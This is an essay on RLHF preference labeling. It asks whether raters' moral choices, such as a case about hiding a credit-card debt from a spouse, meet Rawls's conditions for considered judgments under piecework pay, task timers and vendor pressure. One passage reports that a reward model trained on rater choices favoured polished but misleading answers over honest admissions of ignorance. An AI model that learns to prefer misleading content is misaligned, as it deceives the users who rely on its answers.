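# Piecework Conditions and the Quality of Moral Judgment in Preference Labels

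## What a preference label is and who produces it

A preference label records which of two AI answers to the same prompt a person judged better. Developers of chat assistants collect these labels in bulk for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method in which one model learns to predict people's choices and a second learns to write answers that the first scores highly. The people who choose are called raters (also annotators, labelers or taskers). They usually work for pay through a company that sells their labels to developers.

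Many of these choices have nothing to do with ethics, but some do. For example, a user asks whether to report a friend, or how to keep a secret from a relative, and the two answers differ in what they treat as acceptable. When a rater picks one, the developer gains a data point about right and wrong, even if nobody thought of it that way, and the trained model goes on to answer similar questions for many people. How much moral thought goes into these data points depends on raters' working conditions and on what a label can record.

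### From one question about a debt to a trained model

Suppose a user writes that he owes $14,000 on a credit card his wife doesn't know about, and asks for help keeping the statements from her. The developer's model produces two candidate answers. Answer A suggests a way to start the conversation with her and recommends a debt counsellor, but doesn't help him hide the debt. Answer B gives a tidy list of ways to hide the statements (paperless billing, a second email address, a post office box) and ends with a line in favour of honesty. A rater reads both and clicks on A.

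Very little of this reaches the dataset. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) represents a label as the prompt, the two answers, and a variable that is 1 if the rater preferred the first answer and 0 if she preferred the second. Some interfaces collect more. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the paper behind Anthropic's public preference data, Bai, Jones and colleagues let raters state how strongly they preferred an answer, but then dropped every comparison at the weakest setting and weighted the rest equally. Two raters who chose the same answer above that setting therefore produced the same label, even if one agonised over the debt and the other found it obvious.

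The reward model comes next. This is a language model that outputs a single number, a score, for any prompt and answer. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects scores to choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. The score gap $r_A - r_B$ equals the log odds that a rater chooses A, so if 70% of raters choose A, the fitted gap is $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. Only the gap is meaningful, since adding 10 to both scores leaves the prediction unchanged. During training, each label raises the winner's score relative to the loser's, and raises it more when the reward model had predicted the opposite result.

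A developer will seldom have a 70% for any single prompt, though. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, points out that the standard pipeline treats raters as interchangeable, so that one label per pair should be enough. The 70% then has to emerge from many prompts that resemble each other. Developers also stretch a single reading a long way. In OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe, a rater ranked between four and nine answers at once. Nine answers make 36 pairs, and all 36 go back to one person's understanding of one prompt. (The researchers found these pairs so correlated that the reward model overfitted when they shuffled them together as if they were separate data points.)

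In the last step, the assistant answers a stream of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the assistant toward higher scores, with a penalty for drifting far from where it started. If answers like A score higher than answers like B, the assistant becomes more likely to turn down similar requests, including ones no rater has seen, such as a request involving a gambling loss and a business partner.

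### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses only how often the raters picked A. It does not account for how long a rater thought, or whether she picked A out of concern for the wife or because she dislikes lists.

Liu and colleagues put effort back in, and their two versions make the loss easy to see. In the first, a rater is either committed or flips a coin. Say that 40% of raters read carefully and all of them choose A, while the other 60% click at random. A's share is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the fitted gap is 0.85. That is exactly the gap that would result if everyone had read carefully and 30% had honestly come down on the side of B. The second version multiplies the score gap by an effort parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1:

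$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\theta\,(r_A - r_B))}$$

Full effort with a gap of 0.85 and half effort with a gap of 1.69 both give 70%. Choice frequencies alone determine only the product of effort and gap, so they can't distinguish half-hearted raters with strong views from attentive raters with mild ones.

Neither version covers a rater who is honest, committed to the job, and fast, which is arguably the most important case for moral questions. Her choices follow her first reactions quite reliably and are far from random, so a model of this sort would count them as full effort.

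Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, identify three assumptions behind the pipeline: that the rater has a preference about the answers, that the task captures it, and that combining raters recovers the true signal where they disagree. Critics of RLHF have mostly challenged the third. Ghafouri and colleagues think the first two should be checked first, which seems right for the debt question, because a rater who has never thought about financial secrets between spouses still has to pick an answer.

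A reward model can still predict labelers' choices well. Bai and colleagues compared predicted with actual choices and found that models trained only on helpfulness labels were very well calibrated, while models trained on a mix of helpfulness and harm labels were slightly under-confident. But calibration here means predicting clicks accurately, and it would be just as good if every click were a snap judgment.

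### Which comparisons carry moral content

Ghafouri and colleagues separate comparisons with a clear difference in quality from those that depend on values. To choose between a program that runs and one that crashes, or between a fluent summary and a garbled one, a rater needs competence and some patience. Their examples of value-laden comparisons include harmfulness, political neutrality, emotional support and controversial advice. Honesty and fairness also belong in this group. As a rough test, a comparison depends on values if the two answers differ in how they would have someone treat another person, or if only one of them would mislead the reader.

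How common such comparisons are depends on the dataset. In 2022, OpenAI's raters recorded, among other things, whether each answer gave harmful advice, denigrated a protected class or expressed a moral judgment. Ouyang and colleagues report that these features were too rare to show significant differences between models. Anthropic collected harm comparisons as a separate task, and they make up about 44,000 of the roughly 162,000 comparisons that Bai and colleagues list. Readers may therefore learn very little about the moral comparisons in a dataset from a statistic that covers all of it.

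Real pairs also mix the two kinds. Answer B on the debt is better organised than answer A, and a rater who likes organised answers may never get as far as the wife. Something similar shows up with honesty. Anthropic's raters often preferred answers with links that led nowhere, although the researchers had told them that lying isn't helpful. The reward model trained on their choices was confidently wrong on three test items, and in each a plain admission of ignorance lost to a polished answer with misleading content. (People wrote those test answers, so they were unlike anything in the training data, and three items are not many.)

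A label also depends on the question the rater is asked. In Anthropic's helpfulness task, raters chose the more helpful and honest answer. In the harm task, where they tried to provoke bad behaviour, they chose the more *harmful* one, so a click on B could count for B in one dataset and against it in the other. Reward models trained mainly on one of these datasets did much worse than chance on the other. OpenAI's raters put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the same person, with the same convictions, could properly pick B for the training set and A for the evaluation.

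### From developer to vendor to rater

Developers usually get preference labels through a vendor, a company or platform that recruits raters and sells their labels. OpenAI found about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and screened them with a test that covered, among other things, how well they spotted harmful answers. Anthropic used Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk. At one point about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of its data. The researchers kept raters based on the quality of their written dialogues, conjecturing that people who write well also judge well. The researchers largely let raters use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

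The trade is far larger now. Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, claims more than 900,000 registered experts in 52 countries, according to La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA*. Its general instructions describe the classic task, in which a worker reads a conversation, evaluates two models' answers to the same instruction, decides which is better, and justifies the choice. A Spanish mathematician who works there said he judges answers on instruction-following, accuracy, register and format. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* names Mercor, Surge, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as other brokers between workers and AI labs.

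Platforms that once sent simple labeling to low-wage countries now recruit doctors and lawyers to rank model answers, according to an essay by the sociologist Julián Posada summarised in Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* reports that experts make up 30% of participants on the British platform Prolific. A cardiology degree is a good reason to trust someone's judgment about chest pain, but it is less clear what it adds to their judgment on a moral question like the one about the debt.

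Raters often don't know whom they work for. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (roughly, "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) describes a Mercor worker, under the pseudonym Katya, whose managers spoke only of "the client". Nobody told her what the project was for. This matters when raters compare answers to a moral question, because the better answer about a hidden debt may depend on whether it appears in a bank's help window or in a general chatbot.

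*Per-item pay*, or piecework, is pay for each completed task rather than for each hour. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very high-quality work on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour, but Mechanical Turk workers, whom they paid per task, were much faster and produced about 80% of the data. A *task timer* is the time that a platform allows or expects for one task, after which pay may fall or stop. One contractor told Bianet that her client had cut the time mid-project. A *gold question* is a task with a correct answer fixed in advance, which the client mixes in with ordinary tasks to check on raters. In the scheme that Liu and colleagues tested, raters who pass the check earn a bonus.

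### Agreement between raters

The early papers reported how often two people chose the same answer, and readers still cite these figures as evidence of quality.

| Between whom | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic researchers and raters, about 320 comparisons | about 63% | Bai and colleagues |
| OpenAI's training raters, with each other | 72.6% | Ouyang and colleagues |
| OpenAI's second group of raters, who took no screening test | 77.3% | Ouyang and colleagues |
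| Researchers with each other, earlier work on summaries | 73% | Ouyang and colleagues |
| 50 Prolific participants and Anthropic's published labels | 56.1% | Wu |

Two raters who chose by coin flip would agree 50% of the time, so the baseline for agreement is 50% rather than zero. Two raters drawn at random from a pool that splits 70 to 30 on the debt question agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). OpenAI's unscreened raters agreed with each other more than the screened ones did. That may be an accident of the sample, but it is some evidence against treating agreement as a measure of careful judgment.

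Raters can agree without thinking carefully, and they can think carefully and still disagree. Two raters may each dislike the preachy tone of answer A within three seconds and click B, which raises the agreement rate. Two others may each spend twenty minutes on the problem and disagree about whether the wife's claim to know outweighs the husband's request, which lowers it. Ghafouri and colleagues add a less obvious case, a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative". Her answers will be consistent, but they won't measure what the developer intended. If most raters share her reading, they will also agree with each other. People also don't always keep track of what they chose. Wu's participants failed to notice 91% of the cases in which he secretly swapped their choice for the other answer.

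### Where developers still use human comparisons

People no longer produce all the preference labels used in training. *Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, kept human labels for helpfulness but used an AI model, guided by written principles, to judge harmlessness. Even the harmlessness training relied indirectly on human choices, because it began with an assistant that RLHF had already made helpful.

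Someone has to write the question that an AI judge answers. Under one prompt in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the judge considers whether a response is offensive or discriminatory, whether it aids a dangerous or illegal act, and whether it gives "sensitive or consequential advice without modesty or care". For answer B on the debt, the first two answers would probably be no, and the verdict would depend on the third. With such a judge, much of the moral thinking, if there is any, happens once, when somebody drafts the wording.

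For code, a computer can run the program and reward what works. Most other fields have no such test, so, according to 凤凰网, AI companies now pay professionals to write detailed criteria for good work. Katya wrote criteria like these on her first project, where each task took hours. Her second project was closer to the old rating work, and she scored chatbot conversations for tone and instruction-following.

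Developers' own documents confirm that preference comparisons are still used, but reveal little more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the company engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It also describes post-training as aimed at the values in Anthropic's constitution, a written statement of how the model should behave. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for the same model, lists preference data used during reinforcement learning, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and synthetic data, but doesn't specify whether people or models produced the preference data. The mix was explicit for an earlier model, whose post-training combined human feedback (RLHF) with AI feedback (RLAIF), according to the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.5*.

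OpenAI's practice is less clear. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the company and its vendors create data for a wide variety of tasks, some of it with experienced professionals, and that its own models generate more. The document doesn't mention preference comparisons, but it is too general for that to be evidence that OpenAI has stopped using them.

So at least one leading developer still uses human comparisons in its 2026 training, though nobody outside the company can say how much. These comparisons plausibly matter most where no program can check the answer and no written principle settles it, as with contested personal advice like the debt question. This is an inference, because neither company publishes a breakdown of its labels by subject or the share of the training signal that comes from people.

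## What makes a moral judgment considered

A label doesn't show how hard the rater thought, so a standard for moral labels has to be based on the conditions under which she chose it. The usual starting point is the work of the political philosopher John Rawls, who first set out such conditions in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) and called the judgments that meet them *considered judgments*.

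Rawls wanted a reasonable method for deciding between people's competing interests. He planned to gather moral judgments that deserve some trust, then look for principles that would reproduce them case by case. This only works if he can identify the trustworthy judgments without already assuming the principles, so he starts with the people who judge and then turns to the circumstances in which they judge.

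### The seven conditions of 1951

A competent judge, for Rawls, needs no more than normal intelligence. She knows what an average person knows about the world, along with the particular facts of the case. She looks for reasons on both sides, stays willing to change her mind, and tries to allow for her own biases. She also has what Rawls calls sympathetic knowledge of the interests at stake, either from her own life or by imagining what they mean to the people who have them. None of this mentions her verdicts. If Rawls had admitted only judges who accept certain principles, their judgments could not then count in favour of those principles. (A developer that hires raters because their answers to moral test questions match its own has the same problem.)

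Seven conditions then select among the judgments that such a person makes:

1. The judge is immune from the foreseeable consequences of her judgment. Nobody will punish her, for example, for deciding one way rather than the other.
2. She doesn't stand to gain from the decision in any immediate and personal way.
3. The case involves an actual conflict of interests, which rules out hypothetical cases. Preferably it is also not especially difficult, and of a kind that comes up in ordinary life, so that people have had a chance to think about it.
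4. She has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair opportunity to state their side.
5. She feels certain of her judgment.
6. The judgment is stable, in that competent judges have by and large decided similar cases the same way at other times and places.
7. The judgment is "intuitive with respect to ethical principles", meaning that she didn't reach it by consciously and systematically applying them.

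Rawls includes these conditions for different reasons. He requires immunity and the absence of gain to keep out fear and partiality. He requires inquiry into the facts because a judge who lacks them can only be right by chance. The ban on applying principles, however, is unrelated to the quality of the judgment. Rawls wants to test principles against judgments, and the test would be circular if the judge had used those same principles to decide.

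Rawls allows an intuitive judgment to follow a thorough inquiry into the facts, reflection on what each decision would lead to, and even the use of a common-sense rule, for example that people ought to keep promises. He states that by "intuitive" he doesn't mean "impulsive" or "instinctive". But he sets no minimum time for the verdict. A marriage counsellor who has read the husband's message and both answers closely may see at once that A is better, and nothing on the list disqualifies her judgment for being fast. Speed matters indirectly, because inquiry takes time and a task timer covers the reading as well as the deciding.

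Rawls writes that a considered judgment typically lists the facts and the conflicting interests, then gives one interest preference over the others. It doesn't include reasons, so the lack of a written justification doesn't count against a preference label. But the label also omits the facts and interests that the rater had in view. A rater who clicked on A because she dislikes lists had no conflicting interests in view.

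Under Rawls's stability condition, if a third of competent judges decide one way, a third decide the other way, and the rest don't know, none of these judgments is a considered one. But he applies the condition to people who have already looked into the facts and have nothing to gain. An agreement rate alone can't establish that raters meet those requirements, so it isn't enough to show the quality of their judgments.

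Rawls expects individual predilections to cancel out over many judges and many cases, and developers who pool labels rely on something similar. This should work for quirks that differ from rater to rater, but if raters all rush to meet the same time limit, their errors may lean the same way, and averaging won't remove them.

### The later account, and reflective equilibrium

In the revised edition of his 1971 book *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) gives a much shorter account. Considered judgments are now those "in which our moral capacities are most likely to be displayed without distortion". He sets aside, for example, hesitant judgments, judgments that people make in fear or distress, and judgments on matters where one outcome would benefit them. He presumes that the person is able to decide correctly, has the chance to do so, and wants to, or at least has no wish to decide wrongly.

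The examples illustrate the general idea that, under favourable conditions, the common excuses for making a mistake don't apply. This makes the account easy to extend to work Rawls never had in mind. A rater who could truthfully excuse a bad verdict by saying "I was on my two hundredth task", "I only had forty seconds" or "I would have lost my bonus" was not judging under favourable conditions.

This passage omits two of the older requirements, that the case not be hypothetical and that other judges agree. Rawls even writes that for the purposes of the book only the views of the reader and the author count. For labels, his later position on agreement seems better. A rater who thinks carefully about the debt and ends up in the minority has still made a considered judgment, and a developer who discards it for being unpopular throws away real disagreement. Stability remains useful for judging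 whether one person would give the same verdict again.

Confidence is harder to interpret. Rawls discards hesitant judgments, but a rater can hesitate because she hasn't understood the case or because she understands it well enough to see what the husband and the wife could each say. A rater who reacts to the tone of answer A within three seconds may feel no doubt. High confidence is therefore poor evidence that a rater considered the case, though low confidence is still a decent reason to keep her label out of a training set.

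Considered judgments are only the input to Rawls's method. Suppose a rater judges A better, and someone then proposes a principle that favours B, that an assistant should respect a user's privacy about his own finances. She can reject the principle, narrow it to exclude debts that his wife may have to help repay, or decide that she was wrong about A. *Reflective equilibrium* is the state a person reaches after weighing various moral conceptions and either revising her judgments to fit one of them or keeping her initial convictions. Rawls distinguishes a modest version, in which she considers only conceptions that roughly match what she already thinks, from a demanding one, in which she considers every conception she might plausibly adopt and the arguments for each. Moral philosophy aims at the demanding version, though Rawls doubts that anyone ever reaches it.

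The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* points out that the judgments used in reflective equilibrium have to be views the person actually holds. Labels can fail this requirement even when the rater works carefully. A rater who chooses the more harmful answer because the task asks for it, or who follows a client's rulebook she privately thinks is silly, hasn't reported her own view.

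Fitting a reward model looks a bit like the first half of Rawls's method, since it searches for something that reproduces people's judgments across many cases. But Rawls wanted principles that an ordinary person could state and apply, which a reward model doesn't provide. The standard pipeline also leaves out the second half, in which the rater would see what her choice in the credit card case implies for cases involving a gambling loss and a business partner, and could then change it.

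Rechnitzer and Schmidt propose in *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough* to abandon the conditions on considered judgments, even in moral philosophy. They think the method becomes stronger if people assess suspect judgments during adjustment instead of ignoring them from the start. That may well be right for a philosopher who can keep revising for years. But preference labeling usually has no later adjustment, so a distorted label goes straight into the scores. Any filtering has to happen around when the labeler clicks, or in a later check on the labels.

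### Quick, distorted, or regretted

People who worry about "snap intuitions" in training data may mean that the rater answered quickly, that something distorted her answer, or that she would take it back if she thought about it. They tend to have several of these worries at once, but each can be true without the others.

Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, retells a complaint by the philosopher James Rachels that shows how different faults in a moral judgment get mixed up. A reporter phones an ethicist, lists a few supposed facts about something alarming, and asks for a short quote, preferably a condemnation. The ethicist makes a snap judgment, which tends to repeat accepted wisdom. Speed is the obvious fault, but she also hasn't checked the facts and knows what answer the reporter hopes for. If she had all the facts and no reporter waiting, she might answer just as quickly without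 being at fault.

Judgments on the debt question can combine speed, distortion and stability in different ways. The counsellor's verdict is quick and undistorted, and she would stand by it next week. A rater who clicks on B because answer A sounds preachy makes a quick, distorted judgment, and she might well regret it if someone pointed out that B helps the husband deceive his wife. Another rater takes ten minutes but spends most of them guessing which answer the client wants, so the judgment is slow and still distorted. A third reads everything calmly and picks B, then changes her mind when a friend describes what it was like to discover a spouse's debts. She had overlooked something, though nothing had distorted her first judgment in the ordinary sense.

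A person can also stand by a distorted judgment for life, because prejudice often survives reflection, especially in someone who reflects only with people who share it. So asking raters to reconsider will catch slips, and sometimes ignorance, but it can't be relied on to catch bias. A timestamp shows how long a rater had the task open, but it is little help in detecting ignorance or bias unless the time is too short for her to have read the text.

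### Doubts about trusting considered judgments at all

Some philosophers think that even a moral judgment that meets every condition for being considered deserves little trust. If they are right, better working conditions would only lead people to make their judgments more carefully, and those judgments would still be wrong.

Singer draws on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who told people about a brother and sister, both in college, who sleep together once while travelling. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret, and feel closer afterwards. Most people quickly call it wrong. They mention inbreeding, then remember the contraception. They suggest the siblings could be hurt, although the story makes clear that they weren't. Many end up saying they can't explain why it's wrong but just know it is. Haidt concludes that moral judgments typically come from fast, almost automatic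 responses, and that people mostly use conscious reasoning afterwards to rationalise them.

Haidt uses "intuition" more narrowly than Rawls does. In the definition that Lacewing quotes, a moral intuition appears suddenly in consciousness, without any awareness of having searched for or weighed evidence. Rawls's intuitive judgment may follow plenty of searching and weighing. He doesn't ask people for reasons, so being unable to give them doesn't disqualify a judgment. But the siblings case should worry him, because people kept their verdict when the claims they had cited for it turned out to be false. They had just read the facts, but their verdict didn't depend on them. This suggests a way to check a label. Suppose the husband's message said that his wife already knew about the debt and had asked him to keep the statements out of her sight. A rater who had weighed her interest in knowing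 should then become more willing to choose B. A rater who doesn't was probably reacting to something else.

Haidt's claim also applies to the written justifications that some platforms ask for. If reasoning mostly follows the verdict, a rater's fluent paragraph about honesty in marriage doesn't show how she reached her verdict. Writing it may still slow her down or lead her to notice a problem.

Singer's second source is the psychologist Joshua Greene, who studied runaway-trolley cases. Most people would divert a trolley onto a side track where it kills one person instead of five, but most would not push a large stranger off a footbridge to stop it and save the same number. Greene found more activity in brain areas associated with emotion when people judged "personal" cases like the footbridge. Those who approved of such acts when they minimised harm took longer to answer than those who disapproved.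 Singer thinks we inherited a strong reaction to pushing someone, and none to throwing a switch, because our ancestors lived in small groups where violence was always close-up. He thinks it doesn't matter morally whether a way of killing was available a million years ago, so he sees no point in building a moral theory to match such reactions.

Rawls's conditions exclude judgments influenced by fear or self-interest, but not those shaped by ancestry or upbringing. Singer suggests that people's views on abortion, suicide and voluntary euthanasia may owe a lot to two thousand years of Christianity, even among those who no longer believe. A calm, unhurried rater with no stake in the matter would still have those views. Rawls argued in 1951 that the causes of a judgment don't matter as long as there is a reasonable procedure for testing it. He also let a well-supported principle overrule a considered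 judgment that people come to see as mistaken. Singer replies that if reflective equilibrium can throw out all our ordinary moral beliefs, it is no longer a distinctive method and comes close to being vacuous.

Singer also needs a starting point. He relies on the thought that one death is a lesser tragedy than five, and concedes that someone might call this an intuition. He answers that it would be a rational intuition, unlike those we have because of evolution. Much of the dispute is about whether that distinction is sound. Sandberg and a co-author (2011) defend reflective equilibrium against Singer partly by examining the method he uses in his book *Practical Ethics*.

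The trolley findings are fairly weak evidence about labels. Singer himself calls the brain data preliminary, and a slow answer could just as easily come from someone who is torn as from someone who reasons better. The footbridge and sibling cases are also hypothetical and far-fetched. Rawls excluded such cases in 1951 and asked for conflicts that people know from ordinary life. Money secrets between spouses are one such conflict. But Haidt's claim is broader, and Singer credits him with evidence from a variety of areas, so familiarity alone doesn't settle the matter.

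Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raise the simpler objection that the conditions are too weak. Someone could be calm, well informed, disinterested and completely sure of a plainly monstrous moral view, and it is hard to see why his calm should give the view any initial credibility. A rater pool could easily include a milder case, such as a man who has always believed that a wife has no business knowing about her husband's money. Suppose he reads two answers carefully, picks the one that fits this belief, and would pick it again in a year. His label would count as considered, though most people would say it is wrong.

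This objection seems correct. The conditions remove known sources of error, but they don't guarantee that the resulting judgments are true. A developer who wants labels to be right also needs moral argument, or a defensible choice of whose judgments to collect. But the objection doesn't support judgments made in bad conditions, since the man's view would be no better if he had skimmed the answers.

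### Intuitions that experience has trained

In *The affective dog and its rational tale*, Railton (2014) defends quick judgments. He points to a growing body of neuroscience in which the affective system, which produces emotional responses, looks more like a flexible learning system than the set of buttons, pushed by situations, that critics of moral intuition often picture. If so, a spontaneous assessment can draw on a lot of experience that the person couldn't put into words. *In Defense of Intuition* (Blumenthal-Barby) reports that Railton set out in a 2016 lecture to counter a general distrust of intuitive responses in the social sciences.

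Greene (2017) replies that what we experience as the voice of duty or virtue may simply reflect the limits of what affective learning can compute. He agrees with Railton, though, that moral philosophy needs a better understanding of the mechanisms behind intuitions. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* accepts that intuitions come from surprisingly sophisticated learning, but concludes that philosophers must justify trusting them before using them in arguments.

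If Railton is right, the quality of a rater's intuitions depends heavily on the experience that formed them. Nearly every adult has kept a secret from someone close, or had one kept from them, and has seen some of what followed. That experience is relevant to the debt question. Few raters have comparable experience of, say, deciding when to stop a relative's medical treatment, so a fast verdict there has less behind it. Rating work is unlikely to fill the gap, because even a rater who has compared ten thousand answers never finds out how the marriages they discuss turned out. Her feedback comes through pay and quality checks, which would train her to sense what the client accepts, and she may experience that sense as moral confidence.

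### A checklist for one rating task

Rawls's conditions need some changes before they can be used to judge labels. The ban on applying principles protects his argument from circularity, so it matters only to a developer that plans to test principles against the labels. Competence is a matter of who is chosen as a rater, not of working conditions. The last of the six remaining items, freedom to withhold a verdict, isn't among the conditions Rawls lists, but it follows from them, since a person whose hesitant judgments don't count needs a way to withhold them.

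The table applies these conditions to a rater who sees the husband's message with answers A and B, works under a timer, and earns a fixed amount per comparison. Its last three columns mark where each condition could fail, but how often each does is an empirical question.

| Condition | What it takes here | Clock | Pay | Fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts known | She reads everything to the end and thinks about the wife | Limits how much she can read | Makes careful reading cost her money | Encourages skimming |
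| Attention and calm | She weighs the secrecy, not the layout | Adds hurry | May add worry about earnings | Wears attention down |
| No stake in the answer | Neither A nor B earns her more or gets her into trouble | – | Creates a stake if a bonus or penalty depends on her choice | – |
| Confidence | She finds one answer clearly better | May run out while she is still unsure | – | May lead her to settle for a guess |
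| Stability | She would choose the same answer next week, with the order reversed | Favours whatever she notices first | – | May separate her first hour from her last |
| Freedom to withhold | She can mark "can't tell" at no cost | Leaves no time to explain a doubt | Penalises her if a skipped task earns nothing | Makes any click easier than a decision |

A rater needs to know the facts to make a considered judgment, and reading them takes a minimum amount of time. Suppose the message has 60 words and each of the two answers has 250. At 240 words a minute, a plausible pace for careful reading, the rater needs two minutes and twenty seconds to read them once. If the log shows that she finished in forty seconds, the label doesn't reflect a considered judgment, however good her intuitions are. A rater who ranks nine such answers together needs almost ten minutes to read everything once, without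 rereading. More time won't supply every fact, since the wife never states her side and the rater can only imagine it.

Pay can give raters a stake in finishing or a stake in the answer. A flat rate per comparison pays the same for A as for B, so it doesn't break Rawls's rule against gaining from the decision. It does reduce the rater's opportunity and desire to decide well, because each extra minute spent on the wife's interests lowers the rater's hourly earnings. A gold question on a moral matter can give the rater a stake in the answer. If the client has fixed A as the correct answer and removes raters who choose B, the rater no longer meets Rawls's first requirement, which is to be immune from the consequences of deciding one way.

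Withholding judgment is the item that preference datasets handle worst. In 1951 Rawls allowed for judges who say they don't know how to decide, and in *A Theory of Justice* he remarks that we often don't know what to say. A label that can only be 1 or 0 can't record this uncertainty. Anthropic's practice of dropping comparisons at the weakest preference setting comes closest to accommodating it, provided that raters use the setting honestly and lose nothing by doing so. Without such an option, a rater who can't decide the debt question still has to choose an answer, and the reward model is trained on her guess as if she were sure of it.

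## Time limits, pay and vendors in current rating work

Most public evidence about raters' working conditions comes from workers, their unions and lawyers, and the companies they accuse, all of whom have something at stake. The workers' accounts agree that vendors expect each task to take a certain time, that many workers find that time too short, and that some lose pay when they exceed it. There is much less evidence on how often this happens to people who compare AI answers, and even less on comparisons like the one about the hidden debt.

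### Which jobs the evidence covers

Preference labelers compare two answers to the same prompt. Content moderators instead decide whether a post breaks a platform's rules, and toxicity labelers mark whether a passage contains material such as hate speech or sexual violence. Much of the evidence from Kenya, which has shaped how many people picture the data work industry, concerns moderation and toxicity labeling. It can't simply be applied to preference labeling, because the tasks differ and the material in preference labeling is usually milder.

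Broader surveys of the industry are similarly limited because they cover data workers in general, who may or may not compare AI answers. GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report from Germany's development agency, describes data workers in South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa who work on short-term or micro-contracts, often without written terms, while software monitors their keystrokes, errors and productivity in real time.

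*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, is the most useful source on American workers. It is based on a survey of 160 people and 15 longer interviews, conducted from April to July 2025. The report describes RLHF work separately from content moderation, but its percentages pool everyone from search raters to internet safety evaluators. Even side-by-side comparisons may not produce preference labels. For example, Kirn Gill II, who rates Google products for the vendor Telus, compares the results of two versions of a search algorithm.

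AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes a worker in India who clearly did preference comparisons, analysing and comparing two AI models' answers to a prompt on Outlier, Scale AI's platform. The worker spent about five hours a day on this for around three days and earned roughly $20 to $30, but says Outlier then suspended the account for an alleged policy breach and paid nothing. If that sum covers all 15 hours, full payment would have come to about $1.30 to $2 an hour. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch's accusations of wage theft but didn't answer its specific questions. This is one person's story, and it doesn't mention a time limit.

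### Time limits on Google's projects

Google outsources much of its rating work to vendors, including Telus and GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary. GlobalLogic employs some raters itself and hires others through at least seven staffing firms, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity. A woman who works on Google projects for one of these firms, Digitive, told them that she has five minutes per task and that her employer closely monitors her handling time. "I feel like a factory worker for knowledge," she said. Her task is fact-checking, which may involve reading AI answers but differs from choosing between them.

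Vendors commonly express the limit as an *average estimated time*, or AET. A worker can exceed an AET on one task without breaking a rule, but her average has to come out right. Of the survey's respondents, 69% had jobs that required them to meet such times, and more than half of those felt that the times were often too short to complete the task accurately. For some, an overrun also meant unpaid work. A Telus worker gave the example of a YouTube video that might last three hours and that he or she had five minutes to check for rule violations. If the check took ten minutes, Telus paid for five. (This is moderation, though the worker described the timer as a general feature of RatersHub, the system that tracks time on tasks.)

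The pressure on raters can start with the client. Another Digitive worker recalled a meeting at which the man in charge of all rating projects for Google told staff to get their times down or lose their jobs, because the company hadn't yet secured the project. Dias (2026) reports in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* that researchers at SOMO, a Dutch nonprofit that studies multinational companies, found that technology companies can influence conditions at their contractors by cutting costs and demanding tight deadlines, even when they employ none of the workers.

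More than 60% of respondents at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it to someone else because the estimated time was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. This reflects badly on the time limits, but it also suggests that many workers have some way to avoid giving a verdict they can't stand behind. Raters on Google's projects may now have less freedom to do this. AWU-CWA and TechEquity write that Google used to encourage raters to skip specialised AI answers if they lacked the "critical expertise" to judge them, but in late 2024 began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. For the debt question, this could mean rating the layout and spelling of answer B without considering the wife.

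The survey can't show what share of all raters work this way. The organisers posted it on social media and circulated it through worker networks, so people with complaints had more reason to respond. It is better evidence that these practices exist, since workers at different vendors independently describe them.

Journalists have found similar pressure. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, which summarises a Guardian investigation, mentions a rater who said she was pushed to work faster on sensitive medical topics, such as chemotherapy for bladder cancer. She imagined a patient sitting in a car, searching for the information she was editing. Google told the Guardian that "quality raters" provide external feedback that helps measure how well its systems work, but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models".

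If Google's reply is accurate and covers all these workers, their ratings aren't training labels. The ratings could still affect models indirectly, for example if managers use them to decide which version of a model to release. The reply also fits poorly with other descriptions of the work, such as Goreja (2025), which summarises a WIRED report and says that raters refine Gemini and Google's AI search summaries by rating, rewriting and testing responses. Outsiders can't determine which of these ratings, if any, Google feeds into a reward model.

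### Time limits on Outlier

The work at Outlier is closer to that of a preference rater. According to Clubic, workers there write prompts, rank answers and annotate data. They have 20 minutes to complete each task, and their pay of $20 an hour falls by half if they take longer.

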